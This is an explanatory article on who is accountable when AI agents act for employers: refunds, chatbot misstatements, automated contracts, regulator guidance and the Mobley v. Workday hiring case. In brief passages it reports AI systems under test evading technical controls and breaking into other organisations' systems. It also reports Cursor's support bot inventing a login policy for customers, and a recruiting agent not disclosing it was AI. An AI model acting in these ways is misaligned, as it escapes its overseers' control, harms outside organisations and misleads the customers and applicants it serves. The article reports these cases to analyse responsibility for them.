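# Accountability for AI agents that act at work: employees, customers and delegated decisions

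## What does it mean for an AI agent to act at work without human review?

An AI agent is software, built on an AI model, that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools such as email, payment or booking systems. Companies use agents to answer customers, make bookings, screen job applicants and direct staff. Accountability for an agent's action is the duty to explain it, face judgement for it and put it right. Employment law, consumer law, data protection and moral philosophy all bear on who has that duty. Legislators and judges developed many of the relevant rules for simpler automated tools or human employees, and it is often unclear how far those rules apply to AI agents.

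Agents raise the question more sharply than earlier office software because their output takes effect directly. When a chatbot drafts a wrong answer, a person still reads the draft and decides what to do with it. In ITPro's *How the rise of the AI ‘agent boss’ is reshaping accountability*, Alexander Feick of the security company eSentire says that when an agent fails, it has already contacted a customer or changed a ticket, and somebody has to answer for the outcome.

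### One refund, step by step

In a hypothetical case, a customer writes to an online kitchenware shop late on a Sunday to complain that her £90 kettle leaks. Within a minute, the AI agent that handles the shop's support inbox has read her account, refunded the £90 and emailed her an apology, without an employee seeing any of it.

The shop has set the agent the goal of resolving complaints. When the message arrives, a program passes it to the model, a system that produces text and cannot access a bank account by itself. The model also receives the shop's instructions, perhaps a page of ordinary English on tone, refund policy and when to hand a case to a person, and a list of tools for looking up an account, issuing a refund and sending an email. If the model's output is a request for a tool, the program carries out the request and feeds the result back to the model as more text. The first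 request fetches the customer's order history. With the purchase date now in its input, the model produces a request to refund £90, and the payment system pays. A third request sends the email, and the loop ends.

Whether the payment goes through depends on the agent's permissions, meaning what it is technically able to do. These are easy to confuse with its instructions. A model told "Never refund more than £100" will usually comply, but a payment account that rejects any refund above £100 enforces the limit whatever the model writes.

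An agent's permissions are often much wider than its instructions. For *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, Elsayed and Jones (2026) interviewed ten practitioners in companies that were expanding their use of agents, and found that an agent usually runs with the access rights of the employee who created it. If a finance manager set up the shop's agent, it may be able to refund any order of any size. One interviewee, who worked in healthcare, said a colleague with no clearance to see patient records could reach them through an agent that a cleared employee had built. Both authors work for Credo AI, which sells software for governing AI, so they have some incentive to make the problem look large. But the mechanism they describe follows from how companies grant access, so it doesn't depend on their interviews.

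The audit log is the record left afterwards of who authorised the agent, what it was told, what it did and when. Logs vary a good deal. Elsayed and Jones distinguish a plain log of inputs and outputs from a "decision trace", which also includes the model's tool requests and written reasoning, though that reasoning may not match what actually produced the action. Feick wants a record of who or what started the work, the evidence behind it, the tools the agent used, what it changed and which checks it passed. In the kettle example, a thin log would show that £90 left the shop's account at 11.14 p.m., while a fuller one would also let somebody work out why.

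### Who controlled which choice

If two customers share a name and the lookup tool returns the first match, the same agent could refund the wrong woman and send her the apology, which quotes the other woman's complaint and home address. Several parties would have made choices that led to this mistake, most of them long before Sunday.

| Party | In the example | What that party controlled |
|---|---|---|
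| Developer | The company that trained the model | How reliably the model follows instructions, and whether it tends to ask when a record is ambiguous |
| Vendor | The company that built the support product on the model and sold it to the shop | How the lookup tool matches names, what the log records, which approval settings the shop can choose |
| Deployer | The shop | Whether to use an agent at all, its instructions, its permissions, and which actions wait for a person |
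| Supervising employee | The support worker who answers for the agent's queue | What she does with the alerts and logs that reach her, in the time she has |
| Affected person | Both customers | What one of them wrote in her complaint, and nothing about the agent |

The error would not have happened if the model had asked for an order number, if the lookup tool had required one, or if a shop rule had held back any refund where two names matched. That makes it hard to identify the one decision that went wrong. One company can also fill two roles. A large retailer that builds its own support agent is both vendor and deployer, and a developer that sells finished agents is also the vendor.

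The supervising employee has the least control. In 2025 Jared Spataro, a marketing executive at Microsoft, predicted the rise of the "agent boss", someone who builds agents, delegates to them and manages them. Such a person has real control over tools and permissions. The shop's support worker, by contrast, manages an agent she didn't build. She may not even know where to take a problem. ITPro reports that a third of the 2,025 office workers surveyed by the software company Asana in the United States and Britain in 2025 had no idea whom to contact when an AI-related issue arose.

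### Approval, supervision and inspection

Human review means that a person checks an action an agent has proposed or completed, and has the power to change it. Companies arrange this in roughly three ways.

Under prior approval, the agent prepares the refund and the email, but neither goes out until the support worker approves it. A worker who clicks "approve" hundreds of times a day may not be checking what she approves.

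Under live supervision, the agent acts on its own while a supervisor watches a screen of open cases and can interrupt. This suits long jobs, such as working through a week of supplier invoices. It works badly for a kettle refund, which takes a second or two, because the supervisor would have to spot a wrong name in that time. Stopping the agent after the refund has gone through would protect only later customers.

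If she inspects the work later, she sees only the record. On Monday morning she may read every entry, a sample of them, or none until an angry customer rings. How much she can still repair depends on the action. The shop can probably recover or absorb a loss of £90, but it cannot take back a person's address once a stranger has read it. The practitioners Elsayed and Jones interviewed feared agents that keep running with no clear human owner to stop them. They feared them more when a failing agent has "write access", the ability to change things as well as look them up, because nobody may be able to reverse the harm.

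Writers on automation often call these arrangements human in the loop, on the loop and out of the loop. The labels are more exact when applied to single actions than to a whole product, since the shop might require approval for refunds above £200 and only log smaller ones. An agent acts without human review when its action takes effect and nobody with the power to change it looks at it, before or after. In the case of the kettle refund, people had made their decisions weeks earlier, about refunds in general.

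Evidence of how much companies let agents act without human review comes mainly from managers describing their own organisations. For a survey released on 3 December, the accounting and consulting firm EY (2026) and Oxford Economics asked 1,754 senior business and government leaders about trust in AI agents. EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026) reports that 41% said their organisations let agents make or approve material business decisions. Agents handled customer-facing tasks at 60% of organisations but could initiate financial transactions at only 21%, and 52% of organisations had real-time oversight of most or all of their agents.

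Another survey gives a more cautious picture. PYMNTS's *Companies Trust AI's Advice but Not Its Actions* (July 2026) reported that 90% of retailers and all wholesalers let agents look things up but not execute anything. Yet in an EY poll of 202 AI decision-makers at large listed US companies, 91% used agents, and 85% of those users had some systems running without real-time human involvement. These results conflict less than they seem to, because a large company needs only one unsupervised system to count as a "yes" in the EY poll, and that system may have nothing to do with customers or money.

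Companies are not moving steadily towards less review. Plumb (2026), in *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes falls*, describes two VentureBeat surveys of organisations that deploy autonomous agents. The share that let some software changes go live on automated checks alone, or were preparing to within a year, fell from 75% in July to 56% in August. Part of such a steep drop in one month is probably due to differences in who answered the surveys.

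All these samples are also not very representative of ordinary employers. ONS, the UK's official statistics body, found that about 35% of British businesses with ten or more staff used AI of any kind in June 2026, and that only 10% of those businesses used it extensively.

### Cause, blame, accountability and liability

When people ask who is responsible for the misdirected refund, they may be asking any of four things.

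One question is who or what caused the harm. Software can cause harm because causing something requires neither fault nor a mind. Here the agent did, because its requests sent the money and the address to the wrong person. A person is to blame only if they also had a fair chance to foresee the problem and act differently. On most accounts that rules out the software, and it very likely rules out the support worker, who was asleep. An organisation can be accountable even if nobody in it behaved badly. The shop owes its customer an explanation and £90 whoever made the mistake. Liability is a legal duty to pay compensation or bear a penalty, and it depends on statutes and contracts as much as on anyone's conduct.

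Causation, blame, accountability and liability need not fall on the same party in a single case. The agent can cause the loss while an engineer at the vendor who knew about the name-matching fault is to blame for it and the shop is accountable to the customer. The developer is liable for none of it unless a law or contract makes it liable.

Distinguishing accountability and liability from blame helps with a dispute that Elsayed and Jones record. They write that regulators think responsibility should lie with the deployer, the organisation that put the agent to work, while practitioners answer that deployers struggle to keep human oversight over every agent and every decision. Both can be right, because the regulators' point is most naturally about accountability and liability, while the practitioners' is about blame. A shop may be blameless for an agent's mistake over one refund and still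 have to put it right. But if a company knows that it cannot oversee the agents it already has, whoever decides to add more can be blamed for that decision.

Many companies seem not to have settled, even internally, who owns a decision when AI is involved. Pogorelec (2026), in *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, reports on a survey of 3,600 decision-makers at companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The research firm Vanson Bourne conducted the survey, and 37% of respondents said that AI had confused who owns a decision. The survey covered chatbots and older kinds of automation as well as agents, and it measured managers' impressions.

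### An AI agent and an agent in law

The word "agent" has a much older legal meaning, and the overlap causes confusion. In law, an agent is a person or firm that another, the principal, has authorised to act on its behalf. An estate agent selling a house is an example, and a shop assistant taking payment also counts for many purposes. Agreements that the agent makes with outsiders within that authority bind the principal. In return, the agent owes the principal duties such as loyalty and obedience to instructions, and the principal can sue an agent who breaks them.

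The shop's refund software fits very little of this. It cannot consent to act for the shop, it owns nothing, and suing it would be pointless. An AI agent is therefore not automatically an agent in law. The more usual approach is to treat it as a tool through which the shop itself acts, much like a cash machine. If a human assistant gives refunds against instructions, a court can ask whether she exceeded her authority, whether the shop let customers believe she had that authority, and whether she should bear part of the loss. Software cannot bear any of the loss. However, the vendor that supplies it can be an agent in law for the employer that uses its product.

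The legal scholar Chesterman (2026), in *They can book trips and manage work projects*, argues that the law can deal with many of the mistakes AI agents make, and that harder questions arise when delegation turns into loss of control. Chesterman's example of lost control is an incident OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, in which AI systems under test evaded technical controls and broke into other organisations' systems. By contrast, the agent that sent the £90 kettle refund to the wrong woman used the tools the shop had given it and stayed within the limits the shop had set.

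## Who answers for what an agent tells, sells or books for a customer?

When an AI agent misinforms a customer or sells her something at the wrong price, the company that deployed it is usually responsible. Judges, legislators and regulators in several countries have come to that view on different legal grounds, and the grounds can determine whether the customer gets a remedy. A customer who complains about false information may have to prove that the company was careless, while one who wants to hold the company to a price its agent agreed to generally doesn't.

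### The bereavement fare

The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt looked on Air Canada's website for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the site's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. According to the reply, customers who needed to travel immediately "or have already travelled" could get the reduced rate by filling in a refund form "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued". The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to the airline's actual policy, which ruled out requests after travel.

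Moffatt bought a ticket for 794.98 Canadian dollars, then a return flight for $845.38, and applied for the refund on 17 November. After months of emails, an Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had given "misleading words", but pointed to the link and said the airline had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot. The airline offered a $200 coupon, which Moffatt did not accept.

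The tribunal treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation, the civil wrong of carelessly making a false statement to someone who then relies on it. Moffatt had to prove five elements, each on the balance of probabilities.

| What Moffatt had to prove | What the tribunal found |
|---|---|
| Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care | It did, because it was a business serving a consumer |
| The statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading | The airline's own policy page contradicted the chatbot |
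| Air Canada made the statement negligently | The airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate |
| Moffatt reasonably relied on it | A customer had no reason to know that one part of the website was right and another wrong |
| The reliance caused a loss | Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full fare |

Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it could not be liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including chatbots. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot.

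The phrase "separate legal entity" is therefore Rivers's reading of the argument, and not necessarily what the airline meant. The argument still fails, because companies are ordinarily liable for what their human representatives tell customers in the course of their work. Treating the chatbot like the staff therefore did not free Air Canada from liability. California has since passed a law, AB 316, that stops defendants from arguing in their defense that an AI system caused the harm autonomously.

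The award was small. An Air Canada employee had told Moffatt by telephone that the bereavement fare was about $380 each way. The tribunal accepted that figure because the airline, which was best placed to know its own fares, offered no other. With taxes and charges, Moffatt should have paid $979.48 for the two flights. Moffatt had paid $1,630.36 by the tribunal's count, so the damages were $650.88, and interest of $36.14 and $125 in tribunal fees brought the total to $812.02. (The tribunal made two ten-dollar slips in its addition, both in the airline's favour. On its own component figures the damages should have been $670.88.)

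### Where the decision is weak

Courts do not have to follow the tribunal's decisions, and neither side argued this case fully. Moffatt had no representative, and an employee appeared for Air Canada. The tribunal generally requires parties to appear without lawyers, as Daly (2024) told other legal academics on a mailing list in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*.

Others on the list disagreed about how much the case had settled. Steve Hedley thought the tribunal had analysed the problem rather superficially. Kelvin Low thought the central holding had to be right: a company can make statements with any technology it likes, predictable or not, but should expect liability if they are false. Barry Allan wondered whether the airline was thinking of the defamation cases, most obviously in England, in which courts held that Google was not responsible for search results produced without human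 intervention. The analogy would be poor because a search engine shows what strangers have written, whereas this chatbot described Air Canada's own fares on the airline's own site.

 

The finding of negligence is harder to defend. Barry Sookman, whose textbook on computer law Canadian judges have relied on, regrets that the tribunal said so little about why the airline was negligent. Rivers's reasons were that Air Canada had not explained why its policy page was more trustworthy than its chatbot, or why customers should have to check one against the other. Those are good reasons to think Moffatt's reliance on the chatbot was reasonable, but they are little help in deciding whether the airline had been careless in building or testing it. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the chatbot, and Sookman suggests that the airline might have defended itself by showing how it had trained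 and tested it.

A defence of reasonable care could succeed when the mistake is an AI agent's. Suppose the online kitchenware shop tests its agent thoroughly and fixes every error it finds, and the agent then answers ten thousand questions about returns and gets three wrong. A court might well find that the shop took reasonable care. The three customers would then lose a claim in negligence even though the agent gave them false information.

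*Moffatt* may not have involved AI. Sookman later added, citing the Canadian Bar Association's magazine, that Air Canada's chatbot was not developed using AI. If so, the case applies old law about programmed computers and offers little guidance on systems whose answers nobody wrote. The chatbot also was not an AI agent, because it only gave information and did not make bookings or issue refunds.

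Another company might also have more success relying on its contract terms. Air Canada relied on conditions in its tariff, the standard terms on which it carries passengers, but never supplied the text, and the tribunal held that it had not proved a contractual defence. Sookman points out that businesses commonly disclaim liability for chatbot errors in their terms of service. The tribunal did not have to decide whether such a disclaimer would work against a consumer.

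Under some consumer statutes, a customer does not have to prove that the trader failed to take reasonable care. Section 50 of the UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015 makes what a trader tells a consumer about a service a term of the contract if she takes it into account when deciding to buy. If an agent's statement counts as the trader's own, she need only show that the service did not match it, regardless of how the trader tested the agent.

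### Contracts that software makes

A contract normally needs two parties who intend to agree. When an agent sells a kettle at midnight, nobody at the shop knows the sale is happening, so it may seem odd to say the shop intended it.

Judges faced this problem long before language models. Sookman cites a US appeals court that in 1972 held the insurer State Farm to a policy renewal its computer had made. The court wrote, "If the computer does not think like a man, it is man's fault." A British Columbia judge later adopted a passage from Sookman's textbook stating that a program is a tool of the person who uses it, and that the necessary intention comes from the programming and use of the computer. That reasoning is harder to accept when a model produces a price nobody chose than when a program applies a price list, where somebody chose each price.

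The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law adopted by every US state except New York, defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that somebody uses to start an action or respond to a message without review by an individual. This definition is broad enough to cover both a ticket machine and an AI agent. Under Section 14, electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew of their actions or reviewed the terms. Despite the name, the drafters' commentary treats an electronic agent as a tool and holds whoever uses it responsible for the results.

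UNCITRAL's *Model Law on Automated Contracting* deals more fully with software that acts unexpectedly. UNCITRAL is the UN body that drafts model commercial laws, and the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on this one in December 2024. It binds nobody until a country enacts it. Under Article 7, the parties to a contract can agree on a procedure for deciding who an automated system's action is attributed to. If they haven't, it is attributed to the person who uses the system to take that action, and that person cannot disown it "on the sole ground that the outcome was unexpected".

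Businesses that trade with each other through software may want to settle such matters in advance. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains draft standard clauses for doing so, which the European Law Institute has not yet approved. A customer chatting with a shop's support agent cannot negotiate such terms.

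Even when an agent's action is attributed to someone, the contract can still fail for mistake. Broadly, under Article 8 of the Model Law, the other party cannot rely on an action if they knew or should have known that the system's user could not reasonably have expected it.

The leading case on mistaken prices in automated trading is *Quoine v B2C2*, which Singapore's Court of Appeal decided in 2020. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with a program. In April 2017 a fault cut off the exchange's supply of outside prices. B2C2's programmer had set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one unit of ether, another cryptocurrency, for when market data ran short. The exchange's software matched B2C2's offers with customers whose positions it was forcibly closing, and B2C2 sold ether at roughly 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

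Quoine argued that the contracts were void because B2C2 knew the buyers had made a mistake. But no person at B2C2 had known about the trades as they happened. The majority reasoned that the programs were deterministic, always giving the same output for the same input, and so looked to the state of mind of the programmer who had set them up. He had not chosen the fallback price knowing that only a mistaken buyer would accept it, so the contracts stood and Quoine was liable for reversing them. Jonathan Mance dissented and would have asked whether a reasonable trader who learned of the trades would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong.

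### A discount and a boiler

Suppose the kitchenware shop has instructed its agent to offer discounts of no more than 10%. A customer mentions that her last order came late, and the agent offers her a £90 kettle at 25% off. She pays £67.50. The sale very likely binds the shop under both the American statute and the Model Law, because she never saw the 10% limit and a 25% discount is not an unusual offer to a disappointed customer.

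If a customer has spent half an hour feeding the agent false claims about a staff discount until it quotes her 90p, the shop has a good defence. She knows the shop doesn't mean to sell at that price, and courts in the English tradition will not let a buyer hold a seller to an offer she knows is a mistake. A quote of £20 would be harder for the shop to contest. A judge would probably ask what the shop usually charges, whether it was holding a sale and what she had typed.

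None of this requires looking for a state of mind in the model. When a person is buying, the court can examine what she knew, just as it would if a shop assistant had misread a label. *Quoine* becomes more relevant if the customer uses an AI agent of her own, because then nobody on either side has seen the price. The majority's approach is awkward to apply in that case, because a language model's output is hard to trace to any decision a programmer made about price, and in practice it may vary between runs. Mance's question is easier to adapt, since it depends only on how the deal would look to a reasonable person who came upon it.

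Bookings can also raise the question of what the parties agreed to. Suppose a customer asks a heating company's agent for a boiler repair, and the agent books an annual service instead. If the agent told her that a repair was booked, the company has probably promised a repair and breaks the contract by providing only a service. If the confirmation clearly described an annual service and she clicked "accept", the company has a better case, and she may have to argue instead that the agent misled her. The American statute lets an individual undo her own mistake, such as a wrong date, if the software gave her no chance to correct it and she acts promptly, but it has no equivalent rule for software that misreads a correct request.

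Employers carry the same risk when they are buying. If an office agent told to book a meeting room for 12 people books one for 120, the hotel can generally hold the employer to the booking unless the hotel should have noticed the mistake.

### Cursor's invented policy

In April 2025, customers of Cursor, an AI coding tool made by the company Anysphere, were logged out whenever they switched between devices. Some wrote to customer support. Goldman (2025), in *A customer support AI went rogue*, reports that "Sam" replied by email that the logouts were "expected behavior" under a new login policy. The email, which eWeek quotes, presented "one device per subscription" as a core security feature. Sam was an AI support bot, and no such policy existed.

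Users spread the story on Reddit and Hacker News, and some reported cancelling their subscriptions. Michael Truell, a co-founder of Anysphere, then publicly denied that the policy existed, blamed the bot's reply and apologised. According to Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*, which quotes The Register, the company refunded the developer who had raised the issue and began labelling AI responses in its support email. It also fixed the software fault that had caused the logouts on slow connections.

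Anysphere explained the mistake and corrected much of it without a court order. Few customers would have had a strong legal claim. Someone who bought a second subscription because of the email could have argued, like Moffatt, that a false statement had cost them money, but a customer who cancelled in annoyance would have struggled to show a loss.

Cursor's bot is a borderline example of an AI agent because it sent emails by itself but is not known to have done anything else. Amr Awadallah, chief executive of the AI company Vectara, told Goldman that the episode was not the fault of an autonomous agent completing tasks. A similar bot with permission to change accounts might have enforced the policy it invented.

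### What regulators expect

Regulators can act where each customer has lost too little to sue. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) tells businesses in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) that they are responsible for what an AI agent does in the same way as for what an employee does, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. A business that breaks consumer law risks a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers. The law firm RPC notes in *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* that the guidance is not legally binding but usefully indicates what the regulator expects.

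The CMA wants businesses to test an agent before they deploy it, monitor it afterwards and act quickly when it goes wrong. In one of its examples, an agent that handles refunds sometimes overlooks the shop's extended returns policy. Someone with suitable experience should regularly review the agent's exchanges, and the business should correct the prompts or workflow once the fault appears. Testing lowers the risk of breaking the law, but the CMA does not present it as a way to pass responsibility to anyone else.

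The guidance is less clear about how much human review it requires. The CMA asks for "a human in the loop, actively checking" that the agent's decisions are correct, which sounds like approval or live supervision, but in its worked examples it asks only for regular review of past exchanges. A shop that checked a sample of its agent's refunds every Monday would seem to follow the examples, but that check would not protect a customer whose address the agent had sent to a stranger on Sunday.

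Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), discussed this at a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026. WCBM's *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI* (2026) quotes him resisting the idea that agents "have wills and desires of their own". He said that when AI companies announced that agents had broken loose, the audit trails showed that people had instructed them. He compared an agent to a hammer and said the man who wielded it should suffer the consequences.

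Ferguson's remarks are not law. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, calls them an enforcement instinct with no rule, statute or court holding behind it. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *A view from DC* that Ferguson also said this was not the time for new laws and that the FTC would use the powers it has.

The hammer comparison fits a person who tells an agent to break into a website, but it fits Cursor's bot much less well because nobody told the bot to invent a login policy. Anysphere's responsibility must have another basis, such as its decision to let software answer customers in its name.

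Ferguson's own earlier work supplies a better basis. Two years before the Austin event, *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) objected to the FTC's case against Rytr, which sold an AI writing tool that could draft consumer reviews. The FTC argued that Rytr had given its users the means to deceive people. Ferguson replied that the complaint did not identify a single published review written with the tool. He argued that the supplier of a product with both lawful and unlawful uses is liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use it to break the law. The FTC, which Ferguson chaired by then, set aside the order against Rytr in December 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation*, 2025).

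The dissent and the speech are compatible if they concern different parties. In the dissent, Ferguson says a representation, omission or practice is ordinarily deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning that it bears on their choices. This test does not mention intent, so a company whose support agent invents a policy could be liable for deception even if nobody meant to deceive. The vendor that supplied the agent is closer to Rytr's position, and on Ferguson's view would be liable for the company's deception only if it knew or had reason to know of it. The vendor could still be liable for false claims about its own product. Brinsa notes that Ferguson supported the FTC's case against DoNotPay, which was brought on the same day as Rytr's and accused DoNotPay of deceiving consumers about what its AI could do.

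### Telling customers that they are dealing with AI

Some of the anger at Cursor was about the name "Sam". Cassie Kozyrkov, Google's former chief decision scientist, complained that Cursor had failed to tell users its support "person" was a bot, Goldman reports.

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers of AI systems that deal directly with people to design them so that those people know they are dealing with AI. The system must make this clear by the time of the first interaction at the latest. The duty does not apply if the fact would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. A chat window headed "virtual assistant" might meet that test, but an email signed "Sam" almost certainly would not. A provider that breaches the duty can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

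The provider is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. When a shop buys a finished support agent, the provider is usually the vendor, but a shop that builds its own agent is the provider.

British law has no rule for customer service as direct as Article 50. The CMA asks businesses to consider labelling an agent as AI, and says they should tell customers if knowing might affect their decisions. This leaves more to judgement. Knowing might matter little to a customer checking a delivery date but a great deal to one deciding whether to trust advice about cancelling a contract. Job applicants have a similar interest in knowing, but an AI agent called Luna did not tell the applicants it dealt with that it was AI.

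A label saying that an answer comes from an AI lets the customer decide how far to trust it, and perhaps ask for a person, but the label alone does not shift responsibility for the answer away from the company. In *Moffatt*, both sides accepted that no Air Canada employee had typed the chatbot's replies, and the tribunal still found it reasonable for the customer to believe what the chatbot said about the airline's fares.

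## Who answers when software rejects a job applicant?

A rejected job applicant usually has only a short email, whereas Jake Moffatt knew what the chatbot had told him and which airline ran it. The applicant may not know whether software scored her application, who made that software or what score it gave her, and she cannot compare her treatment with that of other applicants.

Under American discrimination law, an employer is responsible for how it selects staff, whether a manager or a program screens the applicants. It is less clear whether the company that made the program is also responsible. The main case testing this is *Mobley v. Workday*, which began in federal court in California in 2023 and has not reached trial. No court has found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone. The tools at issue match applications to job postings and rank them. They aren't AI agents in the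 full sense, unlike Luna, which deals with applicants itself.

### More than a hundred applications

Workday sells personnel software that employers use to collect and process job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has a disability, says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's screening features and was rejected every time. In February 2023 he sued Workday, rather than the employers, for discrimination based on race, age and disability.

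According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*, Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024 because it did not show how laws written for employers applied to a software company, or which practice had harmed him. He filed a more detailed complaint a month later, alleging that some of the rejections had arrived outside business hours and within an hour of his applying, and that Workday's AI relied on biased training data. In July 2024 Lin allowed part of the case to proceed, reasoning that the number and timing of the rejections made it plausible that the software was automatically rejecting him for something other than his qualifications. She dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination.

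At this stage of an American lawsuit, a claim only has to be plausible. The judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and asks whether they would amount to a violation. A rejection that arrives at night, within an hour of the application, is good evidence that nobody read the application, but weak evidence of why the applicant was rejected. An employer whose software turned down everyone without a particular licence would send the same email just as quickly.

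### Why a vendor may be an agent in law

The federal statutes Mobley relies on apply to employers, employment agencies and an employer's agents. Workday argued that it is none of these and only supplies software. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces the statutes, sided with Mobley. The EEOC (2024) argued that Workday could be an employment agency, an agent or an "indirect employer", roughly a company that controls people's access to jobs with another employer, according to JD Supra's *OFCCP Week In Review* (2024).

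Lin rejected the theory that Workday was an employment agency. The definition covers those who regularly "procure" employees for an employer, and according to Mondaq, she found no support for the claim that Workday itself recruited or solicited candidates. Candidates applied to the employers, and Workday's software then processed their applications.

The theory that Workday itself, not its software, is the employers' agent in law survived. Employers have traditionally rejected applicants themselves, and Mobley alleged that Workday's customers had handed part of that job to Workday's algorithms. Lin contrasted this with a spreadsheet. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by age and refuses to interview anyone above a cutoff, the spreadsheet's maker isn't liable. Workday would be in the same position if its software only applied criteria the employer had chosen, but Mobley alleged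 that the software took part in the decision by recommending some candidates and rejecting others.

On this reasoning, a vendor's legal exposure grows as its product supplies more of the judgement. That is awkward for companies that sell recruitment agents, because when they promise that an agent will find the best candidates without supervision, they come close to saying that the employer has delegated the decision.

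An agent in law normally acts under its principal's control, while Workday designs a standard product for thousands of employers, none of which directs its engineers. That is a fair objection to treating Workday as an agent, but excluding vendors from the statutes could leave nobody liable for intentional discrimination. This would happen if a vendor deliberately designed a screening tool to mark down people over 50 and the online kitchenware shop bought it without knowing, because the shop would have no discriminatory intent. The example is a good reason to read "agent" broadly, although it supports liability more strongly for a vendor that meant to discriminate than for one whose product turned out to have uneven results.

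### What a gap in pass rates proves

Mobley's remaining federal claims allege disparate impact, meaning that a practice that looks neutral disproportionately harms a protected group. The claimant does not have to prove that anyone intended this.

Suppose a screening tool passes 300 of 1,000 applicants from one group and 210 of 1,000 from another. The pass rates are 30% and 21%, and the ratio of the lower to the higher is 0.70. Under a 1978 federal guideline, enforcement agencies generally treat a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.80, as evidence of adverse impact. The tool would have had to pass 240 people from the second group to reach that ratio.

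The guideline is a rule of thumb for deciding what to investigate, and it can mislead in both directions. If the tool passes three of ten applicants from one group and two of ten from the other, the ratio of 0.67 fails the guideline, but one different decision would have made the groups equal. If it passes 300 of 1,000 from one group and 250 of 1,000 from the other, the ratio of 0.83 meets the guideline, but chance alone would produce a gap that large only about once in eighty times. In the original example, chance would produce the gap about four times in a million, so luck is a very unlikely explanation. But we can't tell from the figures whether the tool caused the gap or whether, say, fewer people in the second group had a qualification that the job needs.

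The *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) lists what a claimant must prove under the federal age statute: a significant disparity, the particular practice at issue and a causal link between the two. The defendant can then try to justify the practice. In a race or sex case, it must show that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business, and the claimant can still win by identifying an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact that the employer refused to adopt. In an age case, the defendant need only show that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, which is easier.

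The four-fifths guideline covers only race, sex and ethnic group. The largest part of Mobley's case is about age, so no official ratio applies to that part.

### Fifteen thousand older applicants

On 16 May 2025 Lin let Mobley invite other people to join the age claim, a collective action that people must opt into. The group was everyone aged 40 or over who had applied through Workday's platform since 24 September 2020 and been "denied employment recommendations". Lin defined that phrase to mean that Workday's AI had scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application, that the result was something other than a recommendation to hire, and that either the employer received that result or Workday rejected the applicant automatically.

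Workday argued that this group had no members, because its software does not recommend people or screen them out. Employers choose which features to switch on, and they can ignore the results. But Mobley could cite Workday's website, which advertised "AI- and ML-driven job recommendations" and the time saved by "automatically dispositioning" candidates, recruiters' jargon that can mean rejecting them.

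Workday had also described one tool, Candidate Skills Match, which extracts skills from the job posting and the applicant's materials, compares them, and reports the match to the employer on a scale from "strong" to "low". Lin thought that someone marked "low" could count as having been refused a recommendation, even if only the employer could reject the applicant. She left open whether a "fair" or "good" rating would count as well.

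Both accounts of who decides could be true of the same vacancy. A recruiter with 400 applications sorted from strong to low may interview ten people from the top and reject the bottom 300 without opening them. She makes the decision, but the software determines which applications she sees. The most useful evidence would be data on how often recruiters open low-rated applications and move them forward. Experiments on people who review AI recommendations are also relevant.

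Lin also held that an applicant who wants the court to stop the practice needn't show that she would have got the job, because the injury is having to compete on unequal terms. An applicant who wants money may have to show that she was qualified. Workday objected that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period, so notices might go to hundreds of millions of people. Lin answered that the scale of the alleged discrimination was no reason to keep applicants from hearing about the case.

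The order only allowed those notices, and the test for granting it was lenient. Lin later extended the group to people whom Workday's HiredScore features had scored or ranked, although Workday had acquired HiredScore separately and said it used different algorithms.

### The case in 2026

Workday has kept trying to narrow the case. In March Lin allowed the disparate-impact claims to proceed but asked the plaintiffs to fix some of their California and disability claims, as Law360's *Some AI Hiring Discrimination Claims Survive Dismissal Attempt* (2026) reports. Workday then sought an early appeal on whether the federal age statute lets job applicants bring disparate-impact claims, but the court refused, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Federal appeals courts in Chicago and Atlanta have held that the relevant provision protects only existing employees, so Workday may still win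 on this point without anyone examining its software.

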